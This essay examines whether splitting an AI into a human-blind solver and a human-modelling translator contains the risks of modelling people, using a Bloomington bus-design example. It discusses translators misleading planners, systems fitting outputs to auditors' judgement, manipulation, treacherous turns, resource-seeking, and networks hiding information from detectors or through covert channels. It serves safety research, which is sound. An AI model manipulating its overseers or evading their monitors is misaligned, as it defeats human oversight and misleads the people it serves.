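# Does a human-facing translator contain the risks of modelling people, or only move them?

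## The two components and the dangers of modelling people

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence divide a system into two components. The stronger one, the solver, receives a formally stated problem and returns a solution. The other, the translator, turns people's requests into formal problems and the solver's solutions into explanations. The division is meant to keep the solver human-blind, meaning that it holds little or no information about people, because a powerful system without such information should be easier to oversee.

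The translator cannot do without a human model, which is any representation in an AI system, explicit or implicit, that predicts what people believe, want, approve or do. To turn a vague request into the right problem, it must predict what somebody meant, and to explain an answer, it must predict what somebody will understand. Designers who worry about human models have then moved them from one component to another, and it is an open question how much that achieves.

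### From a request to a bus map

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the dangers of human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main example is a single, very capable system that designs a mass transit system for a new city. If the job is instead divided between a translator and a solver, a planner first writes that the city needs buses that get people to work and to the hospital without long waits, and that it can pay for about sixty of them. The translator turns this into a mathematical problem, a step called formalisation. The solver returns a set of routes, ideally with a certificate, which is evidence, such as a formal proof, that a small program can check so that nobody has to trust the solver. The translator then tells the planner what the design does and why it is good.

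*AlphaTransit* (Poudel, Swaminathan and Li, 2026) sets out such a formal problem for transit routes in Bloomington, Indiana, and its program needs no model of the planner. The roads become a graph, with junctions as points and road segments as lines between them, and a table derived from census data gives the number of trips per hour from each point to every other. A design consists of 16 routes with at most 14 points each. Because there are about 10^82 candidate route sets, the program builds routes one junction at a time, searches ahead before each choice, and learns from a traffic simulation that scores the finished network. An earlier program for the same city, presented in *Learning to Design City-scale Transit Routes* (Poudel and Li, 2025), also needs no model of the planner. It reached service rates 25.6% higher and waits 30.9% shorter than the existing bus network, on the assumption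 that a large share of travellers go by bus.

The planner's wishes enter through the specification, the formal statement of what a solution must achieve or avoid. In *AlphaTransit*, the specification is mostly a score. The score adds 60 times the share of all travel demand that the buses can reach and 45 times the share they carry. It subtracts 20 times the average wait (as a fraction of half an hour) and smaller amounts for time on board, overlapping routes and fleet size, and it adds a bonus for well-filled buses. Poudel and colleagues point out that planners with different goals can set different weights, but the weights are still value judgements. Everything else equal, cutting the average wait by ten minutes raises the score as much as bringing another 11% of the city's travel demand within reach of a bus. The average wait counts only passengers whom the network serves, so someone who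 waits for a bus that never comes does not raise it, though the coverage and service terms will reflect the loss. A planner who asked for short waits may not know that she has accepted these choices.

A certificate requires a proof, not just a good score in a simulation. For the bus network, it might be a proof that the timetable never needs more than sixty vehicles, or that every address lies within 500 metres of a stop. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form, in which a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets its specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the solution will operate. Because the proof is relative to that model, it would remain valid even if the table of trips were ten years out of date and the buses could run empty as a result.

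Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that world models will often have to include human behaviour. The Bloomington model already does. Its passengers take the shortest path to their destination, and a fixed share of trips goes by bus regardless of the quality of service. By the definition above, that is a human model, though a very simple one, so human-blindness is a matter of degree. The *Behaviorist genie* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, likewise describes an AI that may model minds, but only in as much detail as an approved class of models allows.

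### Where the translator can mislead

The translator can mislead the planner in the problem it writes and in the explanation it gives, and the certificate covers only what happens between the two.

Suppose the planner wants everybody to reach the hospital quickly, and the translator writes a problem that minimises the average journey time. The solver may then leave one distant district with a two-hour trip, because too few people live there to affect the average much. The design correctly solves the problem as written, and its certificate passes every check, but it isn't the network the planner wanted.

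Language models, which would serve as the translators today, often make mistakes of this sort. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, where the code that states the problem fails to run or the solver finds it infeasible, from semantic errors, where the code runs and returns an answer but violates the intent of the request. Semantic errors were more common on IndustryOR, a benchmark of optimisation problems written in ordinary language. When the model reviewed its own work three times, it repaired 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. The paper's own correction method, which trains a second model to judge whether code matches the request, still solved only 64.3% of the IndustryOR problems. The main experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and a stronger one should do better. The gap between the two kinds of error is more likely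 to last than the exact figures, because code that misreads a request can run without any sign of a mistake.

*VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how small the error can be. A timber merchant has storage for 200,000 units, but the faulty formal problem divides that capacity by 10,000, so the solver treats the warehouse as full at 20. The faulty version looks very like the correct one and runs without raising an error. Both papers describe accidental errors, but a translator that had learned in training to prefer problems with impressive answers would leave errors in the same place, and they would be just as hard to see.

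At the second point, the explanation, the planner receives sixteen lists of junctions that mean little to her and a paragraph from the translator that she can understand. Every sentence in the paragraph can be true even if it leaves out the district that lost its night bus. The paragraph can also hide anything that went wrong at the first point, because the planner relies on the translator to tell her what problem the solver worked on, unless she can read the formal problem herself or pays somebody who can.

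### Six dangers

Audits become less independent when a system models the people who will inspect its work. Kumar and Garrabrant have the planner first run the system on an invented city and inspect the result. The design looks good, and arguments and figures support it. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval after a short look. A human model captures the procedures. A system with such a model may have fitted the design to the planner's judgement at the expense of the buses, and she has only that judgement to rely on to find out. They compare this to a pupil who studies past tests instead of the material. The higher the pupil's score, the less it reveals about what the pupil has learned. In their technical terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs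 and the audit, which is how much knowing one tells about the other.

Leaving out the human model does not make the audit fully independent. If a planner rejects flawed designs and has engineers rework the system until she sees no more flaws, she is also selecting for designs whose flaws she can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure much weaker, because it acts once per revision, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against her judgement all the time.

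In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers trained a language model to write summaries that hired labellers would prefer. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and they tended to choose summaries that copied because copied sentences are quick to check. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries by human writers. The labellers strongly preferred the copied summaries to the human ones, though the researchers thought the human ones were better. Copying also kept the model truthful, with 29 of 30 summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before training. Fitting the model to the labellers' habits therefore sacrificed original wording, which they weren't checking for, but not accuracy.

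Programming errors do more harm when they act on information about human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant gave the toy example of a system with the wrong sign in front of its objective, and OpenAI's team made this mistake later that year. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the change also flipped the term that keeps the model close to natural language, so the model stayed fluent while being trained to produce whatever the labellers rated worst. The labellers' instructions were to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI wrote that the result "was not gibberish but maximally bad output". The same error in the score for Bloomington would produce a bus network that hardly anyone could reach,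 but one look at the map would reveal the problem.

Manipulation means influencing people's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. A good psychological model makes this much easier because it can predict which mistakes people are likely to make and which loopholes they are likely to overlook. In the transit case, a system might predict that the planner will check the city centre closely but skim the suburbs, and so put every weak route in the suburbs. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". They mean that a small change, such as an implementation error, could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses those models against them.

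Third parties can make threats against a system that gives weight to what people care about. Suppose the transit system has standing authority over the network and an accurate encoding of residents' welfare. A contractor who wants the maintenance business could threaten to strand hospital patients, and the threat would have force because the system gives weight to their welfare. A program that solves one fixed problem and stops has nothing to concede. The danger from threats grows as the encoding of human values gets better. Kumar and Garrabrant attribute this danger to poor security rather than wrong values.

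Simulated people might have experiences that matter morally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the improper treatment of such beings "mind crime". To find out how residents would cope with an overcrowded night service, a very powerful system might simulate thousands of them in such detail that the simulated people suffer, and repeat the test for every design it is considering. The passengers in *AlphaTransit* don't raise this concern because they are only entries in a table. The danger depends on how detailed the simulation is, and nobody can say with any confidence how much detail is too much.

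Unexpected agents are subsystems that pursue their own goals, though no designer put them there. People are agents, and predicting accurately what an agent will do may require something that plans as the agent does. A system that learns to forecast how a bus company will bid for the routes could develop a component that schemes for contracts during training. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only slightly. They separate these last two dangers from the others because both depend on a further claim, that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like.

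### Moving, shrinking and disappearing

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on systems without human models. For such systems to be useful, they wrote, useful tasks have to be turned into well-specified, human-independent ones, either by people alone or by systems that do not model people. They were therefore not proposing the kind of translator described above, though they admitted that it is hard to see how to automate the step without a human model. They called the decision whether to use human models a "configuration bit", to be set early. The divided design leaves human models out of the solver, which their argument supports, but uses them in the translator, which their argument counts against.

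According to the separation view, splitting strong problem-solving from human modelling lowers total risk, because the component best at finding clever solutions has the least information it could use to deceive anyone. The translator can be a weaker system with a narrower job, and people have a fair chance of testing and correcting it.

According to the relocation view, the split moves the dangers to the translator without reducing them much, because the translator determines both what the solver works on and what people believe about the result. To grasp difficult requests and explain solutions that its users could not have found, the translator will need a detailed model of people and considerable ability of its own. For most users, it will also be the only source of information about what the solver did.

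In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a doubt that applies to both sides of this dispute. He found it hard to imagine people being able to more or less control an AI until it starts thinking about people. He thought such a failure would point to a deeper problem that would probably cause trouble anyway. If he is right, preventing the solver from modelling people adds little safety, however well the translator works.

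The two views are easier to compare one danger at a time. A danger disappears when neither component can still cause it. Mind crime would disappear if the solver represented passengers as numbers and the translator never simulated anybody in detail. A danger moves when the translator can cause it about as easily as the single system could have, with consequences about as bad. Manipulation, for example, moves if the translator understands the planner as well as the single system would have. A danger shrinks when it remains possible but becomes less likely or less harmful, for instance because the translator is too weak to plan an elaborate deception or because an engineer can compare the formal problem with the planner's request. A danger can also grow when it moves from the solver to the translator. Nobody has proved that the explanation is correct, but a planner who hears that a small program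 has checked the proof may read the explanation less carefully than she would have read the unproved claims of a single system.

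## The case for keeping the strongest system ignorant of people

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted designers to decide early whether to use human models. They argued that if modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, "it is best to not do it at all". MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted this passage when announcing the post. The worst outcome is presumably a system in between that knows enough about people to exploit their judgement but too little to serve their wishes reliably.

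In the divided design, the solver does not model people at all, and the translator, if it goes well, models them very well. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal excludes such a translator, because they wanted either people alone or a system without a human model to do the formalisation. *AlphaTransit* is an example of the first option, since the researchers chose the score for Bloomington's buses and its weights themselves. For the second, a planner could enter the size of the fleet and the longest wait she will accept on a form, and a fixed program would turn her entries into equations. The program has no model of what she means by a long wait, so she has to decide that herself. A translator makes the decision for her, and to make it well it has to predict what she would choose.

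This departure weakens the audits, which were Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later debated the subject with Garrabrant, compared human approval to a test set in his Alignment Newsletter. A test set is the examples that developers hold back from training so that they can test a system fairly. In the divided design the solver has not seen the test, but the translator has, and the translator writes the explanation that she approves or rejects. Her approval of the explanation alone is therefore weak evidence, however little the solver knows about people. She can recover some independence by checking the routes without the translator, for instance by paying an engineer to run them through a separate traffic simulator.

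Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that training data matters. An AI that learns in a virtual world generated by a program seems much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video made by people. A developer could avoid human-made data when training a solver, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a translator that has to understand ordinary requests.

### What an overseer can tell apart

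By 2021 Garrabrant believed that the post had missed the strongest reason for avoiding human models. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of a conversation he had that February with Shah, who was by then at DeepMind. The post had warned that modelling people is close to manipulating them, which sounds like a claim about how easily a system might slip from one into the other. Garrabrant still thought that it might, but his main worry was now that an overseer who looks inside a system may be unable to tell which of the two it is doing.

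An overseer could forbid a system to think about people at all, or forbid it only to manipulate them. Enforcing the wider ban only requires detecting whether the system is thinking about people. Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious work might make this possible even for a system far more intelligent than its overseers, if the system worked on something like physics. To enforce the narrower ban, the overseer would have to distinguish a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them, and he saw no hope of doing that.

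The bus planner's case shows why the narrower ban is so much harder to enforce. Suppose a translator predicts that she will skim the pages about the suburbs. Both an honest translator and a manipulative one need this prediction, the first to move the suburb that lost its night bus to the top of the first page, and the second to leave it where she will miss it. An overseer who finds the prediction can't tell which kind of translator it is without tracing how the prediction is used through every later step and judging whether the result helps the planner or exploits her. A system that calculates the load on a bridge has no honest use for such a prediction, so an overseer who finds one there can switch the system off without tracing how it is used.

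Nobody yet has a reliable way to enforce even the wider ban. Garrabrant pictured something like a test for mutual information between the system and people, but he doubted that the standard measure would work, partly because nobody can compute it for such systems. He thought the right concept might not exist yet. He mentioned efforts to keep race out of credit scoring as a rough model. Developers check whether they can work out an applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring network, and train the network until they can't. The test for human models would have to cover everything about people and work much better. It would also have to cope with a network that learns to store the information in a form the test misses, which is a risk whenever developers train a network against a detector.

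By Garrabrant's argument, splitting the system makes only the solver easier to oversee. A single system that reads the planner's request and designs the routes has to model the planner, so it couldn't work under the wider ban. That leaves the overseer with the narrower ban, which she can't enforce. After the split, she can apply the wider ban to the solver. The translator still has to model the planner, so it can only be put under the narrower ban, and nothing in the argument makes it easier to oversee than the single system was. The split can reduce how much ability is poorly overseen, but only if the translator is kept weak.

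The solver in the transit example also needs some model of people, since a ban on everything to do with people would remove even Bloomington's very simple simulated passengers. The overseer has to permit models of passengers and forbid models of planners, which becomes harder as the passengers become more realistic. For example, a simulated passenger who gives up on an unreliable route after two bad mornings is already forming beliefs about a service. The boundary is much clearer in physics, which was Garrabrant's own example.

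A solver that knew nothing about people might still reason about agents in general. Someone in the audience pointed out that such a system might recognize its operators as agents and attack them without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found this frightening, though less so than a system that thinks about people. He also worried that no system could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents. Shah agreed that anyone who wanted to exclude dangerous reasoning should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. If Garrabrant's worry is right, a solver restricted in this way might be too weak to be useful.

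### Shah's objections

Shah objected to the 2019 post because he thought that useful behaviour requires a lot of information about what people want. He measured this information in bits, each of which halves the range of behaviours a system might adopt. A general preference for plans with few side effects supplies only a few bits. A very useful system needs many more and has to interpret them correctly. By the time it does, it understands people well and therefore has a human model, whether or not anybody meant to build one. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that a system without a human model will not be very useful, and that developers will turn to other techniques.

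The Bloomington problem suggests that this depends on the task. Picking one set of routes out of 10^82 takes about 272 bits, but the planner has to supply far fewer. Somebody sets a handful of weights, and then the road map, the table of trips and the search determine the rest. If a short formula can express what someone wants, a solver can do a lot with very little information about that person. Shah's objection has more force for a request such as "make the city centre pleasant again", for which nobody has a formula. The divided design doesn't refute him on such requests, since it relies on the translator to understand people.

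He also asked who could give up the performance that human models provide. One possibility was very strong global coordination. Another was a single developer so far ahead of its rivals that it could use a human-blind system to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Shah thought this second option particularly unlikely to work, because the system would have to help its owners gain enormous power without being able to consider how society would react to its actions. A translator makes the design easier to sell, so the solver's developer may not need such a lead. But customers will prefer the translator that understands them best, and this commercial pressure works against the safety case, which depends on a translator that understands them no better than the work requires.

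In their 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant spent much of their time on how people train a system to reason, which they can do by rewarding its results or the steps by which it reached them. A reward for results can be almost independent of people, as when a traffic simulator scores a finished bus network. Shah said that feedback on reasoning is different because there seems to be no correct rule for judging reasoning that doesn't come from people. The trainers use their own judgement, and the system learns about them from their verdicts. In Bensinger's transcript, Shah says he hadn't appreciated this point until Garrabrant led him to it. He guessed, using figures he admitted he had made up, that such feedback would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% in a marketing system, which would already contain a lot of it.

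This supports Garrabrant's claim that common safety methods bring in models of people even when the task does not need them. Two such methods are iterated distillation and amplification, in which a system learns from people who answer questions with the help of earlier AI systems, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In both, people normally judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and neither Shah nor Garrabrant thought that the methods' supporters would want to change that.

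But the same point is also Shah's main objection to the human-blind solver. If feedback on reasoning carries information about people, a solver kept ignorant of them has to do without that feedback, and Shah thinks that human oversight of a system's reasoning could make the system much safer. Garrabrant acknowledged that a solver that does not learn how to reason from people has to find out through a long search, which he likened to evolution, and may end up reasoning in an alien way that its overseers struggle to follow.

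That is a problem for the oversight argument, which assumes that an overseer can recognise thoughts about people. Suppose she finds a quantity inside the bus solver that rises whenever a route passes near the town hall. It might represent rush-hour crowding, or how closely somebody will inspect that part of the map. If the system had learned to reason from people, she would have some idea of where to look for the answer. In an alien system, she may not be able to tell, and then she cannot enforce even the wider ban. Garrabrant at one point suggested that training with human feedback might be riskier, but then retreated to the weaker claim that the two approaches have different kinds of risk and that researchers should study both.

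Shah also doubted that ignorance would protect anyone from a solver of unlimited ability. He mostly accepted the argument for a system somewhat more intelligent than people. Such a system could hardly carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to turn on its overseers, because it would need to predict them. But a far more intelligent solver with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there and could learn about them very quickly. Shah hoped that training a system on human feedback might at least instill a real aim to do what people want. Garrabrant answered that he did not want to rely on human-blind systems forever. In the divided design, then, a check on what the solver knows about people goes out of date each time its developers make the solver stronger.

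Garrabrant and Shah disagreed less than a list of objections suggests, since neither expected systems without human models to be enough on their own. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability to the claim that such systems are much easier to align, and a small but not negligible one to the claim that they could do enough to "save the world". He was dissatisfied with every plan he knew, so those odds were enough for him to want more research. Shah considered the route through human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work, and preferred to improve a plan that might halve the risk. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. The divided design requires less of the solver than Garrabrant's plan did, because the solver doesn't have to be useful without help. But the design also has to solve a problem that Garrabrant regarded as hopeless,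 at least for a translator of superhuman ability.

### STEM AI

Without a translator, the solver closely resembles STEM AI, a proposal named after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it as training a model purely on abstract problems in these fields, while people use transparency tools, which partly reveal a model's internal workings, to ensure that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger assessed the proposal with two questions about safety and two about competitiveness.

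He first asked whether STEM AI is outer aligned, meaning that people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. He thought it probably was not. In the limit, the best solver of scientific problems would adopt intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, that set it against people. This is close to Shah's worry about a far stronger solver, and it means that the safety of STEM AI depends on keeping the model from reaching that limit.

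Hubinger's other safety question, inner alignment, was whether training would produce the intended model. The hope is that a model that never considers anything outside its scientific problems can't form plans against people. But Hubinger pointed out that such a model could still create another model that considers other things. For example, a solver might write a search program to find better routes, and that program might then model the inspectors. He suggested that developers could try to prevent the model from developing any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it ignores the later consequences of its outputs. He hoped both would be easier without human models, because modelling agents makes a model more likely to become an agent.

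Hubinger considered whether such a system would be competitive. He thought the cost of training it would depend on how much harder or easier machine learning finds scientific problems than language and robotics. The larger doubt was whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for, since a model restricted to science and engineering can't run a company or negotiate a contract. It might still cure major diseases or develop nanotechnology, and he thought the economic gains from such work could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI.

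Hubinger also pointed out that STEM AI, unlike the ten other proposals, cannot help with AI alignment. This matters if people want their first advanced AI to help them align the second. STEM AI's safety depends on not modelling people, but aligning an AI with people requires modelling them. STEM AI could therefore make the world more dangerous, since its inventions might make powerful AI much easier to build without making anyone better at building it safely. Hubinger suggested that developers could direct it towards technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole brain emulation, but he was unsure how far this would work. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant mentions brain scanning as a possible goal for such a system but admits he does not know how to get there.

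A translator would remove part of this weakness. It could extract the mathematical parts of an alignment problem, such as whether a proposed training method converges, and send them to the solver. The translator, which is the weaker component, would still have to handle the parts about what people want, and this is the work that Hubinger thought STEM AI could not do.

### A calculation with invented numbers

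A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Let the risk from a component be the product of three probabilities: that training has given it a tendency to mislead the planner (its incentive), that an attempt would succeed if nobody were checking (its ability), and that the attempt would go undetected. The numbers are invented, so only the comparison between cases matters.

In a hypothetical case, the single system has an incentive of 0.2, an ability of 0.5 and an even chance of escaping detection. If the system is split into a translator and a solver, the translator has the same incentive and chance of escaping detection, since Garrabrant's argument gives no reason to expect better oversight, but its ability is only 0.1 because it is weaker. The solver's ability is 0.02 because it has almost no information about the planner, and an overseer who can enforce the wider ban misses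 only one attempt in five.

| Case | Translator | Solver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | none | none | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Split | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0008 | 0.0108 |
| Split, translator's incentive raised to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.0408 |
| Split, translator's ability also raised to 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.0008 | 0.0608 |

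With the original numbers, the split cuts the risk by almost four-fifths, as the separation view would predict. The translator accounts for more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so further work to keep the solver ignorant would help very little. The translator's incentive may rise if training rewards it whenever the planner likes its explanations. If the incentive reaches 0.8, most of the benefit is lost. A modest improvement in ability, of the sort customers would ask for, then makes the split riskier than the single system, which means the relocation view was too optimistic.

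How capable the translator can safely be depends heavily on its incentive to mislead. At an incentive of 0.2, its ability could rise to about 0.49, almost that of the single system, before the split lost its advantage. At 0.8, the limit is about 0.12. A developer who can't keep the incentive low therefore has to accept a weak translator.

Multiplying the three factors assumes they are independent, which they aren't. A translator that is better at misleading the planner is probably better at misleading the overseer too, so the last factor should rise with ability. The two components are not independent either. If the solver learned enough about people from its problems to become as able and as hard to check as the single system, it alone would contribute 0.05, and the original split would total 0.06.

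The sum leaves out honest mistakes. A translator with no incentive to mislead anyone can still write the wrong problem, as the faulty warehouse capacity in *VeriSimpl* showed, and a solver with an alien way of reasoning can fail for reasons unrelated to people. The sum also gives every deception the same weight, though a misleading paragraph about a new pathogen could do far more harm than one about night buses.

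The table also omits Kumar and Garrabrant's own proposal, in which people write the formal problem and interpret the solution themselves. This would remove the translator's share and leave only the solver's 0.0008. On these numbers that is by far the safest arrangement, but the sum leaves out the loss of requests that people cannot formalise without help.

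## How much a solver can learn about people from its problems

In the calculation with invented numbers, the solver added little risk because it had almost no information about the planner. But information about people can still reach the solver through its training data, the problems the translator sends, or people's verdicts on finished designs. Enough of this leakage would cancel the benefit of the separation.

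### Removing a subject from the training data

There doesn't seem to be a published attempt to train a language model without knowledge of people, so the best evidence comes from attempts to remove knowledge of other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and filtered the training data using technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

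The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions with four options, after dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.0% right and the strictly filtered one got 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, no better than guessing. The average on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, from 56.05% to 55.53%.

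The filtered models also resisted later training on the subject, for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information explains this resistance. They also note that a model can be independent of the removed documents and still have learned something about their subject from the remaining training data.

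The most important result for a divided system is that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use facts that filtering had kept out of their memory when the prompt supplied them. The researchers used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models performed well, as the unfiltered model did.

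A solver that reads the translator's messages is in the same position. Its developers may have kept every trace of people out of its training data, but it would learn what they had left out from a note that the planner rarely checks the suburbs. The test is a limited guide because the models only had to find an answer in a short text, and they could read English and knew ordinary biology. A solver trained only on equations would have much less to connect the note to. This is a good reason to restrict the translator to formal problems, though the translator could still encode the note in the numbers.

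O'Brien and colleagues suggest this weakness could be useful, because a provider could keep hazardous knowledge in a database and let the model consult it only when it works for trusted users. Similarly, a solver could receive facts about passengers for one bus network and lose them when the job is done, as long as it keeps no memory between problems.

Filtering would probably work less well for knowledge of people than it did for biology. O'Brien's team suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Knowledge of people is spread through almost everything people write, including bus timetables and chemistry textbooks. A filter strict enough to remove it would leave very little ordinary text, which is another reason to train a human-blind solver on data generated by a program.

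Small remnants may matter too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of French in English documents. They removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by deleting single tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model then predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one thirtieth. But when the token filter was already accurate, even a small rise in the rate at which it mislabelled tokens made it much less effective.

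The filtered models could still distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models were separating what was in their training data from what was not. A human-blind solver might similarly be able to detect that a problem involves something missing from its training data, without being able to identify it.

Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could also filter out text about alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of the traps that researchers set for misbehaving models, but they did not try this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by removing most discussion of AI systems, which meant discarding 9.3% of the main training data. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in invented situations. Filtering lowered the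 share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data was more effective, lowering the share to 9%. However, the test measured what the models chose, so it is weak evidence of how well they could have predicted an overseer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the choice of training data as a way to build strong safeguards, but warns that experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results. A developer who wanted to know whether a solver was human-blind would face these difficulties and would also have no general test for knowledge of people.

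### What the problems give away

Even with perfect training data, the solver has to receive problems that people wrote for human purposes. Kumar and Garrabrant called this the difficulty of implicit human models. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they pointed out that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers tuned the puzzles to encode practical human problems.

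A solver can learn a good deal about people from the Bloomington bus problem. The table of trips shows where people travel, so a solver might guess where they live and work. The score shows what the planner cares about, and its main weights are all multiples of five, which faintly suggests that whoever chose them counts in base ten.

The physical world also contains information about people. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah and colleagues, 2019) observes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Its algorithm infers from a single state of the world what people must have wanted for it to look like that. If a road map shows a detour around a cemetery, for example, somebody probably preferred the longer road to moving the graves. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to more complex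 simulated environments, where its algorithm recovered a specific skill from one state that a skilled agent had reached.

Both methods work backwards from the result to the actions that produced it, and the 2019 algorithm uses a model of how people behave. They show that the result contains the information, but a solver without such a model might not be able to extract it. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, reports evidence that an agent learning by trial and error picks up human preferences if its environment contains at least simulated people, but not if it contains none. On that evidence, a solver that practises on simulated passengers will learn something about passengers. How much it can learn depends on how realistic the simulated passengers are, and the ones in Bloomington are very simple.

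### An upper limit

Information theory gives a limit for any solver, however capable. Let P be the facts about people, F all the formal problems the solver receives, and Y everything it produces. The mutual information I(P; Y) is the number of bits Y reveals about P.

Suppose the solver has no access to P except through F. Once F is known, Y depends only on the solver's own workings and random choices, so it reveals nothing further about P. In symbols, I(P; Y | F) = 0. There are two ways to write the information that F and Y together give about P:

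I(P; F) + I(P; Y | F) = I(P; Y) + I(P; F | Y)

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. It follows that I(P; Y) is at most I(P; F), a result known as the data processing inequality. F can't reveal more about P than F contains, and it can't contain more bits than it takes to write down. Therefore:

I(P; Y) ≤ I(P; F) ≤ length of F in bits

If the translator sends 40 problems of 3,000 bits each, the solver's designs can together carry at most 120,000 bits (15 kilobytes) about people. That is roughly 2,500 words of English, enough for a detailed sketch of the planner's habits. If the developer wipes the solver's memory after every problem, each design can carry at most 3,000 bits, or about 60 words.

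Real problems can be much longer. For a network of 100 junctions, a table of trips from each junction to every other has 9,900 entries. At ten bits per entry, the table takes up 99,000 bits, almost as many as the 40 problems in the example together. Most of those bits describe passengers rather than how planners judge designs, but the limit counts them all, so it is weakest for the problems that involve people most.

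The main assumption is that nothing in the solver's design or training depends on P. This is false for every language model trained on human text. The count also has to include everything that passes to the solver, such as error messages, requests to try again, and information sent through covert channels like the timing of messages. Later problems can respond to earlier designs, as long as each problem is counted.

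Limiting the number of bits a solver receives also doesn't limit the harm they can do. A short message is most dangerous when the solver already has most of what it needs to interpret it. About 33 bits are enough to pick one person out of eight billion if the solver already has a list of everyone, but they would be meaningless to a solver that has no information about people.

A deeper difficulty with P is that mutual information measures how two things vary together, and there is only one human species. If what people are like is a fixed fact, its mutual information with anything is zero, even for a solver that has read the whole internet, so the limit is true but useless. A comment under Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) makes the related point that nobody can repeat the whole training process in many worlds where humans are different.

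One proposal in the comment is to train a second model to extract facts about people from the solver's internal states, and to train the solver until the second model can no longer do so. But if the second model already knows about people, its correct answers don't show what the solver knows. If its developers keep it from learning about people by limiting its training time or computing power, the solver may be able to hide the facts from it.

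The limit does make sense for things that vary. Planners differ from city to city, so it is meaningful to ask how much a design reveals about which planner ordered it. For facts about people in general, algorithmic information theory offers a partial solution. It needs no probabilities, because it measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A similar inequality holds, with small corrections, but no procedure can find the shortest program for every object. An engineer can still count the bits in F, but she can't use the theory to confirm that the solver started with no information about people.

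### Choosing among finished designs

Approval is the remaining source of leakage. Suppose the solver produces N designs for the same problem and the planner takes the one she likes best. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that selection by the planner favours hidden flaws less strongly than optimisation inside the system. They did not quantify the difference, but it can be quantified for this simple kind of selection.

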